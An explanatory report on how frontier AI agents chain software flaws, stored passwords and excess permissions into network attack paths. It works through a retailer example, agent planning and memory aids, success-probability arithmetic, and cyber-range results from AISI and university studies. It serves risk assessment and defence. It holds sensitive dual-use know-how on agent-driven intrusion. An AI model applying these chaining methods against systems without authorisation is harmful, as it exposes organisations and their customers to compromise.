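# How frontier AI models chain vulnerabilities into attack paths, and whether that shortens the exploitation window

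## Vulnerabilities, attack paths and the time defenders have

An attack path is a sequence of weaknesses that leads from an attacker's starting point to a goal, such as a company's customer records, with each step making the next one possible. Chaining means combining separate weaknesses into such a path and then following it. Criminals, spies and the testers companies hire to imitate them have worked this way for decades, and AI systems can now do some of this work. In April 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ) told company leaders in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* that attackers can use the flaws such systems find "at a greater speed and scale than before". Such warnings concern both what AI can do and how much time it leaves defenders.

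### Flaws, settings and fixes

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to, such as read another customer's files. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system open to attack even though the software works as intended, for instance one that lets anyone read a folder or gives an account more rights than it needs. Specialists make these mistakes too. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found misconfigurations in its own cloud systems when it searched them with frontier models, the most advanced AI models at the time.

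Definitions of a vulnerability differ on whether they include insecure settings. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists configuration among the causes of a vulnerability. The CVE programme uses a narrower definition. It gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, a CVE, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. According to NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US standards institute, the programme counts only weaknesses in the "computational logic" of software and hardware. A password that an employee left in a file therefore gets no CVE. Nobody announces it, no vendor issues a fix for it, and statistics built on CVE records don't include it.

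Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws in those records. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) used a database of 418,263 CVE records in early November 2026 and found evidence of exploitation for 3,690, less than 1%.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in Google's yearly count, which found 90 zero-days in 2025. Some research, such as *SoK* (2025), a review of automated software repair, uses the word more loosely for any flaw that still lacks a fix, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Once a fix is released, the flaw becomes an n-day, which is publicly known but still open on every machine without the fix. For an organisation that installs fixes late, an n-day is nearly as serious a problem as a zero-day.

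MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attackers' techniques, observes that intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary rights but need higher ones to reach their objective. Gaining more rights than one was given is called privilege escalation, and intruders can do it by exploiting vulnerabilities or misconfigurations. Moving from one compromised machine or account to another is called lateral movement. Intruders may do this without exploiting a software flaw, by logging in with valid passwords and using the system's own tools, which MITRE notes can be harder to detect. In a company's Windows network, they usually aim for a domain administrator account, which controls all machines and users.

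### Three minor findings and a customer database

Suppose that a retailer asks a security firm to examine its systems, and the firm reports three things.

The public web server runs an outdated component with a known vulnerability that lets an outsider read some of the server's files. Those files hold product pages and settings, so the firm rates the flaw medium. One settings file contains a password, but only staff who already work on the server should see that file, so the firm rates this problem low. The password belongs to a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. The program produces a nightly sales report and needs only the sales totals, but an administrator in a hurry once gave the account rights over the entire database. The firm lists this as something to tidy up.

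Each rating is defensible, but a stranger can combine the three findings to get the customer database. In the diagram below, square brackets mark conditions that held before the attack. The other lines are results, and each result requires both of the items connected to it from above.

```
[web server open to internet]    [outdated component]
               \                    /
         attacker reads files on the server    [password in a file]
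                          \                      /
              attacker knows the account's password    [log-in page open to internet]
                                \                        /
                    attacker logs in as the service account    [account has too many rights]


\                         /
                              attacker reads the customer database
```

The retailer needs two of the bracketed conditions, the open web server and the open log-in page, to do business, so they are not weaknesses. Removing any of the other three breaks the path. The easiest to remove may well be the one the firm rated lowest, because changing a password and storing it properly takes minutes.

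Real chains can also consist of software flaws alone. Charrier and colleagues report that several of the attacks on phones discovered in 2025 combined three or more vulnerabilities, because phone makers have added enough internal barriers that one flaw often no longer gives an attacker full access. Attacks on company networks more often resemble the retailer's case, where the attacker gets in through a software flaw and then uses passwords and excessive permissions to go further.

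Drawings like this one are called attack graphs, and they are much older than language models. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler described a program that would build them from a file of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. Each point in the graph is a stage of an attack, and each line is an action, weighted by a measure such as its chance of success or the effort it takes. Standard algorithms can then find the shortest path through the graph, which is the attack that is most likely to succeed or takes the least effort, depending on the weights. Phillips and Swiler also complained that the scanners of the time gave administrators items to fix but did not identify "linked attacks potentially more harmful than individual attacks", which is still true of many lists of findings.

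At first, teams of testers drew attack graphs by hand, which *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* calls impractical beyond about a hundred points. Early automated methods also struggled, because the number of possible situations grows very quickly. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), cite an exercise with only five machines and eight exploits, in which a computer took two hours to produce a graph of 5,948 points and 68,364 connections.

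Their remedy was to draw single facts, as in the retailer's graph, instead of whole situations. They treat an exploit as a rule that if a set of conditions holds, a set of results follows. They also assume that an attacker never loses anything already gained. A program can then work outwards in layers. It first marks every fact the attacker can reach in one step, then every fact that becomes reachable as a result, and stops when a round adds nothing new. For the retailer, reading the files is in layer one and the customer database is in layer four. With |*A*| facts and |*E*| exploits, the work grows at most in proportion to |*A*|² × |*E*|, whereas with earlier methods it grew exponentially. The graph for the five-machine exercise needs at most 229 points.

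Software could find attack paths more than twenty years ago, but only if someone had first described every machine, account and exploit in the required form. Phillips and Swiler expected that writing those descriptions by hand would be tedious and error-prone, and hoped for tools to automate it. An AI agent, by contrast, can learn about a network while moving through it, because it is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, stress that the model is the core of an agent but not the whole of it. They also cite the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which programs without language models found and exploited flaws with no human help.

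Ammann and colleagues deliberately left out of their graphs the possibility that someone catches the attacker halfway. Whether that happens depends largely on time.

### Three intervals

Since at least 2000, researchers have described a vulnerability's life as a series of dated events. The usual order is discovery, fix, disclosure, first working exploit, first attack, and installation of the fix on a given system. The table illustrates these events with invented dates for the flaw in the retailer's outdated component. Day 0 is the day the flaw becomes public.

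| Day | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | A researcher discovers the flaw and tells the component's developer | |
| −10 | The developer finishes a fix | |
| 0 | The developer releases the fix and discloses the flaw | Exploitation window and exposure time begin |
| 5 | Someone publishes a working exploit | |
| 9 | An attacker uses the flaw for the first time, against another company | Exploitation window ends: 9 days |
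| 20 | An intruder enters the retailer's server at 14:00 and reads the database at 16:00 | Entry-to-control time: 2 hours |
| 30 | The retailer installs the fix | Exposure time ends: 30 days |

The exploitation window is the time between a flaw or its fix becoming public and its first use in an attack. Each flaw has one window, which is the same for everyone who runs the software. Exposure time is how long a particular system stays attackable before its owner fixes it, so it varies by owner. The window applies to a product and exposure time to a single installation of it, a distinction CERT/CC illustrates with a make and model of car and the car in somebody's driveway. Entry-to-control time is the time within a single break-in from the attacker's first access to control of the network or another final goal, here the database.

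Exposure time has more than one accepted starting point. A 2015 framework that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy build on counts from the date of the fix to the date of its installation, which measures how promptly an owner acts. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, starts the count when the developer first releases the flawed code. By that count, the retailer may have been exposed for years. Both counts end when the owner installs the fix.

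The events also don't always come in the order of the table. Charrier and colleagues describe an extortion campaign against users of Oracle's business software in which the attackers were exploiting a zero-day by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. The exploitation window for such a flaw is negative because the attack comes before the patch, so even the quickest owner could not have installed a fix in time.

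The retailer's other two weaknesses, the stored password and the account's excess rights, have no exploitation window because nobody disclosed them. They had been exposed since the day they were created. A faster patch would have blocked this attack path, but both weaknesses would still be there on day 31 for an attacker to use with the next flaw in the web server.

Each interval also needs a different defence. If the first attack had come on day 1 instead of day 9 and the retailer had still patched on day 30, it would have been exposed to a flaw in active use for 29 days instead of 21, and the remedy would be to patch sooner. If the intruder had needed five minutes instead of two hours, faster patching would not have helped against someone already inside. The retailer would have needed to detect and stop the intruder within five minutes, or to have withheld the rights from the service account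 beforehand.

### Two separate claims

The claim that AI models can chain weaknesses into working attack paths is separate from the claim that they shorten the time defenders have. Either can be true without the other, but discussions of AI and hacking often treat them as one. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists "advanced chaining" and a collapsing time to patch n-days as separate worries about frontier models.

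A model could be very good at chaining vulnerabilities without shortening the exploitation window. Given the retailer's network on day 20, it would combine an n-day that criminals already use with a password and an account that nobody had looked at. Attackers would still have first exploited the flaw on day 9. The model might, however, shorten the time from entry to control and increase the number of networks worth attacking.

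The window could also shrink without chaining. A model that turns a newly published fix into an exploit for that one flaw brings the first attack forward, even if it cannot carry the attack further. It may not even need the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch, working from only a rough idea of the flaw. *Offense at Scale*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, argues that a model can change the economics of an attack by speeding up its hardest steps, without handling the full sequence. People can also shorten the window by ordinary means. Charrier and colleagues see a narrowing gap between the disclosure of n-days and their widespread use by Chinese state-linked groups, which they attribute to these groups getting better at developing exploits and sharing them with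 one another.

In the late summer of 2026, attackers exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printing. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that attackers were already using the flaws when the maker issued its fix on 27 August, and that an intruder began building exploits with AI four days later. The intruder's AI agents therefore did not shorten the exploitation window, which was already negative. Inside networks, however, they could move very fast. The security company GreyNoise found that they went from first access to domain administrator in seven minutes at one American high school, though they gained that level of control at only 12 of the organisations they attacked.

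## How a model turns separate weaknesses into an attack path

The retailer's attack graph shows the complete path, but an intruder who reaches the web server doesn't have the graph and must discover each part of the path. An AI agent does this by repeatedly running commands and reading the results. The model itself only reads and writes text, so a surrounding program runs the commands it writes and returns the target machine's response.

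### Observing, trying and revising

At the retailer, the agent might first observe that the web server runs an outdated component and record that this lets it read some files. It then hypothesizes that one of those files contains a password, finds one in a settings file and records it. Its next hypothesis is that the password works on the login page. The agent tries it with an administrator's name, and the page rejects it. Either the password or the name could be wrong, so the agent returns to the settings file, sees that the password belongs to the reporting program's account, and logs in with that account.

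The agent got through because its records were accurate and because it changed its hypothesis after the rejection. An agent can fail at either. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving through a simulated company network and distinguished revision from repetition. An agent revises when it changes its hypothesis or strategy, or gathers evidence that could settle whether the hypothesis is right. Switching tools while keeping the assumption that failed counts as repetition. Several agents had a password for one account, assumed it would also work for another, and kept trying it with different tools after it failed.

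The researchers took the best run of each of four models from late 2025 and had five other models judge it. In the first of two scenarios, the judges saw no meaningful revision in 5 of 20 verdicts when a human expert had divided the attack into subtasks. That rose to 15 of 20 when the agent divided the attack itself, and to all 20 when it also had to explore the network and set its own intermediate goals. One exception was a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed to extract passwords from a machine, switched to trying common passwords on many accounts, and reached its goal. No human checked the verdicts, and the study covers few runs, so it identifies a type of failure but doesn't show how common it is in today's agents.

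Agents also recorded successes that had not happened. Some assumed that a program was working because it had started, and based their next steps on that assumption.

### What scanners, worms and planners do instead

A vulnerability scanner compares the software and settings on a network with a catalogue of known problems and lists the matches. At the retailer, it would list the outdated component and might list the account's excessive rights. But it would not take a password from the web server and try it on the log-in page.

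A scripted worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can carry out several steps in a row, but its author chose those steps before releasing it. If the worm looks for passwords in one file and the retailer keeps them in another, it fails. An agent can read the list of files and pick the one likely to contain passwords.

A classical attack planner comes closer because it joins weaknesses, using rules much like those in Ammann and colleagues' attack graphs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that the planner will find a sequence of known actions that reaches the goal if one exists. But like the early graph programs, the traditional version needs a complete description of the target. It also requires the result of every action to be known in advance, and even the result of a simple network scan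 is unknown until the scan finishes.

A language model can start with neither, and can interpret an error message that nobody anticipated, but it lacks the planner's guarantee. Wang and colleagues watched Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, download an exploit and then abandon it to write another for a different target. It also skipped investigative steps and repeated work it had already done. An agent can also run a scanner or consult a planner as one of its actions.

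An agent can also find flaws without managing to chain them. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 agent systems, all using DeepSeek-V3.2, twice each on a web application with two flaws that were useful only together. One flaw let a visitor store a file on the server, and the other could make the application run it. In 10 of the 30 runs, the agent missed at least one flaw. In 11 it found both but never began to combine them, in 4 it began to combine them but failed, and in 5 it completed the chain.

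### Chains inside one program and paths across a network

The two flaws in that test were in a single application. Chaining flaws within one application requires a detailed understanding of that software, and an attacker who can obtain a copy can practice on it in private. When a path crosses a network, each step may be simple, but the attacker has to keep track of which passwords work on which machines and what each account is allowed to do. Many of those facts are specific to that network, so the attacker can't practice the path beforehand.

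Agents fail in different ways on short and long attacks. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed runs of agents built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Some agents had the right idea but lacked a tool or used it incorrectly, which better tools and instructions can fix. Others had the tools but failed at planning or memory. They forgot a password they had found, stuck with a hopeless approach, or explored endlessly without attacking. On web tasks that needed one to three steps, 68% of the failures were tool problems. On a simulated Windows network where attacks needed five to ten steps, 79% were planning and memory problems.

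A good result on single applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on a network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own test, where each of the 120 targets simulates a flaw in one application and may leave an attacker nowhere to move next.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Long paths are difficult even for an agent that is good at every step. If the agent gets only one try at each of *n* steps and succeeds at each with probability *p*, it completes the whole path with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per step, it completes a 32-step path about 3% of the time, and at 95%, about 19% of the time. To complete the path 60% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step.

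Tests show a similar gap between single stages and whole attacks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites one in which agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack, while fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of attacks from start to finish. If each stage independently succeeded 41% of the time, a three-stage attack would succeed about 7% of the time, though a stage score is not exactly a probability.

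Retrying failed steps makes success much more likely. With *k* tries at a step, the agent fails only if all *k* fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table shows the effect for an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tries.

| Tries allowed per step | Success at each step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | about 0.001% |
| 2 | 91% | about 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | about 42% |
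| 4 | 99.2% | about 77% |
| 5 | 99.8% | about 93% |

An agent that repeats each step until it works needs only about 1.4 tries per step on average, or 46 for the whole path. These tries must fit in its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt at the path. A model that recovers from its errors can therefore fail with a small budget and succeed with a larger one.

The formula assumes that each try is independent of the last, which is often false. Suppose that the agent succeeds at 70% of steps on the first try and can never succeed at the other 30%, because it holds a false belief that it does not revise. Its average is still 70%, but its chance of completing 32 steps is 0.001%, whether it gets three tries at each step or three hundred. Repeating a failed step would help only if the agent revised its belief. The formula can also be too pessimistic, since a real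 network may offer a way around a step that fails.

The calculation also assumes that failed tries have no consequences. That was true in the network Lohrasbi and colleagues used, which had no active defender and no penalty for detection. If each failed try instead carried a 10% chance that a defender would notice and remove the intruder, the chance of completing 32 steps with up to three tries per step would fall from about 42% to about 14%. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how a defender who catches only a small share of mistakes can stop most long attacks.

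### Memory and planning aids

A model reads its instructions, its earlier steps and their results through a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. Performance can drop long before the window is full. Deng and colleagues report a test in which accuracy fell from 94% to 78% with the window 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. A model that finds a password at step 3 may therefore fail to use it at step 30.

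Researchers have responded by keeping notes outside the model or by dividing the work among several agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on security agents. Of these, 46 describe systems that use several agents, for example one to plan and others to investigate or attack. Only 10 describe systems that store their findings as a graph of connected facts.

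An early aid was the task tree, an outline of what the agent has tried and what remains. PentestGPT, a system from 2024, had the model maintain this outline as text. In their new version, Deng and colleagues store the tree outside the model and give each branch a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the estimated number of steps left, scaled so that the longest branch gets 1 and the shortest gets 0. *E* is the strength of the evidence, *C* is the share of the context window in use, and *S* is the success rate on that branch so far. The agent gathers more information when a branch's score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between, the model chooses which to do. The system drops a branch if its score stays above 0.8 after several tries.

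For example, the agent at the retailer might weigh two branches when its context window is half full. Guessing an administrator's password is the longer route, has weak evidence behind it (0.3) and has mostly failed (0.1), so it scores 0.79. Logging in with the password from the settings file is shorter, has firm evidence behind it (1.0) and has not been tried yet (0.5), so it scores 0.20. The agent chooses to log in because that branch has the lower score.

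The new system turned back from a branch in 34% of cases, compared with 8% for the original PentestGPT, and switched approach after about 5 steps instead of 12. On the simulated Windows network, GPT-5.2 with a plain command line took over two of the five machines. Better tools alone did not increase that number. Adding the tree search raised it to three, and adding a separate store of passwords, machines and other findings raised it to four.

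Teams of agents have had less consistent results. Peng and colleagues found that single agents did as well as teams on most easy and medium tasks, and that two general coding agents with simple instructions beat most of the specialised systems. On hard tasks, teams could process less text by giving each agent only the part of the record it needed.

Other systems bring back the attack graph. *Incalmo* (2025) describes one that records what its agents discover about a network in a database and uses an attack graph to suggest which machine to attack next. Wang and colleagues let a classical planner list the possible actions while a model chooses among them, carries them out and translates the results into facts for the planner, so nobody has to specify every action's effects beforehand. On 20 tasks that both this hybrid and Claude Code could solve, the hybrid cost 53% less and took 54% less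 time.

In *Thinking in Graphs*, dos Santos (2026) argues that agents chain vulnerabilities poorly because they hold their findings as a flat list of text, and that a graph database removes the problem. The study tested this on an invented Windows network, written as a graph of 48 nodes and 50 connections. A single query returned a seven-link path from a minor weakness to control of the whole network. The answer took roughly 54 tokens (word fragments), about 98% fewer than the 3,500 in the full record that a model would otherwise have had to reread. Three findings that rated medium on their own became critical when the score included the path, but the formula makes this likely because it adds two points to any finding that leads to the goal.

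These measurements come from one run, and no agent explored a live network. The researcher wrote the graph by hand, so it already contained the path that the query found, as with the early attack-graph programs. Building a correct graph from messy output is harder, and dos Santos names it as the main open problem. An agent that records a login that never worked would get an attack path it couldn't use.

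Peng and colleagues also found evidence that a model can chain flaws without such a graph. In their test with two flaws, explicit records seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.2, but the evidence is thin. Two systems that kept such records each succeeded in one of two runs, but so did both general coding agents. With Claude Opus 4.6, three simple systems without explicit memory all completed the chain. A stronger model may not need explicit memory to chain two flaws in one application. External memory and planning still helped on the longer network paths that Deng and colleagues tested, as expected from the arithmetic.

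### Chaining or remembering?

Some attack sequences are so well known that security courses teach them, such as going from one stolen password to domain administrator in a Windows network. A model that follows such a sequence might be reasoning from what it finds in the network or repeating steps from its training data.

A high score does not show whether a model reasoned through a problem or relied on familiarity. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with school mathematics. A model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 can complete the next by familiarity. The exact test question may also be in the training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites an experiment that compared an agent's results on a fixed set of hacking tasks with its results in live competitions. The experiment identified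 71 cases of memorisation, and excluding them lowered the average success rate by 29%.

Researchers try to limit this in several ways. Wang and colleagues disguised their targets so that agents could not recognise them as part of a public collection. *PentestEval* (2025) uses custom targets with unpublished answers and gives every model any facts about a flaw that a task depends on. Deng and colleagues entered their system in a live contest in 2025, where it broke into 10 of 13 new machines for which no solutions were public.

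The system may still have been combining familiar techniques in a new order, as one of its failures suggests. On an older machine that used an undocumented custom protocol, it identified the right service but gave up after three failed attempts. Deng and colleagues conclude that their search method helps an agent navigate known kinds of attack but not invent new ones. Their result applies to models from 2025, and later models may not share this limit.

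Models can also fail to use a technique they remember. In another of Peng and colleagues' tests, agents attacked a web server with a well-known vulnerability. They linked the server's version to the correct CVE in 25 of 30 runs but fully exploited the vulnerability in only 8. In most of the other runs, they read files but never tried to go further.

A model that remembers a general sequence of attack steps still has to find the particular passwords, accounts and machines that make up an attack path. A model that follows a textbook sequence is still chaining if it uses its own observations to check that each step's conditions hold, and changes course when they do not. One could test this by changing a condition during the attack, such as the password of the retailer's service account. An agent that was only reciting the sequence would carry on as though it had logged in, while one that was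 chaining would notice the rejection and look for another way. A remembered plan is no less dangerous to the retailer than an original one, because stored passwords and excessive rights are common, and a plan learned from other networks may need only a few local details to work.

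## Results in simulated company networks

Researchers can test whether an agent chains weaknesses by having it attack a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. The builders usually put an attack path in the range and measure how far along it the agent gets. In a test that AISI reported on 1 December 2026, agents took over a network even though its builders had not put an attack path in it.

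### A hardened network with no planted path

The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

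*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered Windows networks, one each for corporate work, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, the systems signed or encrypted their internal traffic, and protective software ran on the machines. An agent started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no password for it. The agent's only guidance was to gain control of the research network's built-in administrator account.

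AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row. It could still fail sometimes, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of doing the same.

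The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to pass a test with the time to build one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

The agents needed more than known techniques to get through the network. AISI found that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Deng and colleagues described 2025 models as able to navigate known kinds of attack but not invent new ones. Zero Energy is good evidence that the best models have passed that limit.

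GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have done better with more time, more tokens or different instructions. But a second evaluator, Irregular, also measured a large improvement from that model to GPT-6 Astra on different problems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Part of the agents' success came from an error in the range's router, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers. They still had no password, but they were effectively in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

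Zorz lists other features that made the task easier. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections that worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines ran software from before September 2026, without later fixes. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. A small network gives an agent less to search, but also fewer ways in.

Other features of the test may have limited the agents' performance. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could all improve it.

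The agents started from something close to a foothold, so their times resemble the time from entry to control. The median fell by almost two thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The cyber range cannot be used to measure a similar change in the exploitation window, because that window starts at disclosure and the range has no disclosure date.

### From two steps to all thirty-two

AISI has tested more generations of models on an older range, The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent must steal data from a protected internal database. The planted path has 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and figure out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI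 first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the task and later raised the estimate to 20.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the first results, which cover seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table combines these results with later ones.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
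| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

The later steps take longer on average, by AISI's estimate. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run had completed 22 steps, or 69% of the path, but AISI estimated that an expert would need only about 6 of the full path's 14 hours to complete them. That averages about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes per step for the last ten.

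Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the other seven runs must have averaged about 18.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 completed 3. Ten runs each are too few to rank the two models, because a gap of three or more runs would appear about 26% of the time even if both had a true success rate of 45%.

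The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The most recent models in the first study had averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Failure on this range is weak evidence that a model can't attack industrial equipment, because a model can fail before reaching it. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.5 got stuck there too.

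### What a larger budget buys

Opus 4.6 got six steps further in The Last Ones when AISI raised its token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Across the seven models in the first study, the same increase improved results by up to 59%. An attacker can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra technical skill. The software condenses the record of an agent's earlier steps so that the agent can keep working beyond the limit of its context window.

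The relationship is roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

For Opus 4.6, *b* is about 6, so doubling the token budget adds roughly two steps. The first doubling from 10 million tokens takes another 10 million, and the next takes another 20 million. The researchers saw no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects newer models to also keep improving beyond that budget.

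AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. If the formula held up to step 32, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to complete the range, which would cost more than $30,000. Nobody has tested whether it holds that far, and it would fail if Opus 4.6 couldn't complete one of the steps at any budget. But Mythos Preview sometimes completed the range with 100 million tokens, a budget several hundred times smaller than the formula predicts for Opus 4.6.

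An attacker can also spend money on more attempts. An agent that completes an attack in 3 of 10 runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, and one success may be enough. This calculation assumes that a failed run has no consequences, as in these ranges.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI estimates the pace of progress from a collection of tasks narrower than its ranges, such as breaking into a single web application or working out how a program functions. It didn't use the ranges because it had only two when it made its estimates.

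AISI records or estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, meaning it would succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the revised rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

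Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The tasks had become too easy to settle the question, since Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and the longest task takes 12 hours. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

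The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. The trend is also based on few models, although leaving out any one of them still gives a February estimate of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. All the tasks are self-contained, so they are a weak guide to how far models can get through a network.

### Lower scores on university ranges

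University researchers have built ranges with many more networks than AISI's, and agents have scored lower on them. The scores differ partly because the tests used different models and partly because they had different rules.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 were on an attack path and 113 were decoys. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding program Codex, succeeded on 31.7% of the targets when it knew only the address of the entry point. This rose to 43.9% when a target counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. With hints about specific weaknesses, the agent averaged 46.3%.

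The agents spent much of their time on machines with nothing to exploit, and they tended to stop looking once they had broken into something. In one network, the intended path began with a flaw in an internal wiki. The wiki held passwords for the company's code repository, where an attacker could read the source code of another application and find a new flaw in it. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the path.

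Results also varied between attempts. On one machine, GPT-5.5 tried a standard attack program and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit for the same service and got in.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the building of ranges. Its system takes software with known vulnerabilities, works out what an attacker gains from exploiting each one, and links two when the first gives the attacker what the second requires. For example, a flaw that only lets an attacker read files can't lead to one that requires running commands. The system accepts a range only after an AI agent with instructions completes the whole attack. It accepted 1,148 ranges, made by placing each of 287 different attack paths in networks of four sizes.

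Every path has three vulnerable machines, and the agent must take control of each one before it can reach the next. The researchers gave four models one attempt at each range and varied how much the models knew at the start. The table shows the share of ranges in which each model completed all three steps.

| What the agent knows | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
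| Entry address and goal | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Also the layout of the network | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| Also the vulnerable services, their CVEs and any passwords needed | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |

Giving the agents a map of the network helped a little, while giving them the list of weaknesses roughly tripled their success. These agents therefore seem to have had more trouble finding the right weakness than exploiting it. This evidence is limited because the list also included passwords, and a CVE number may have helped the model recall an exploit from its training data.

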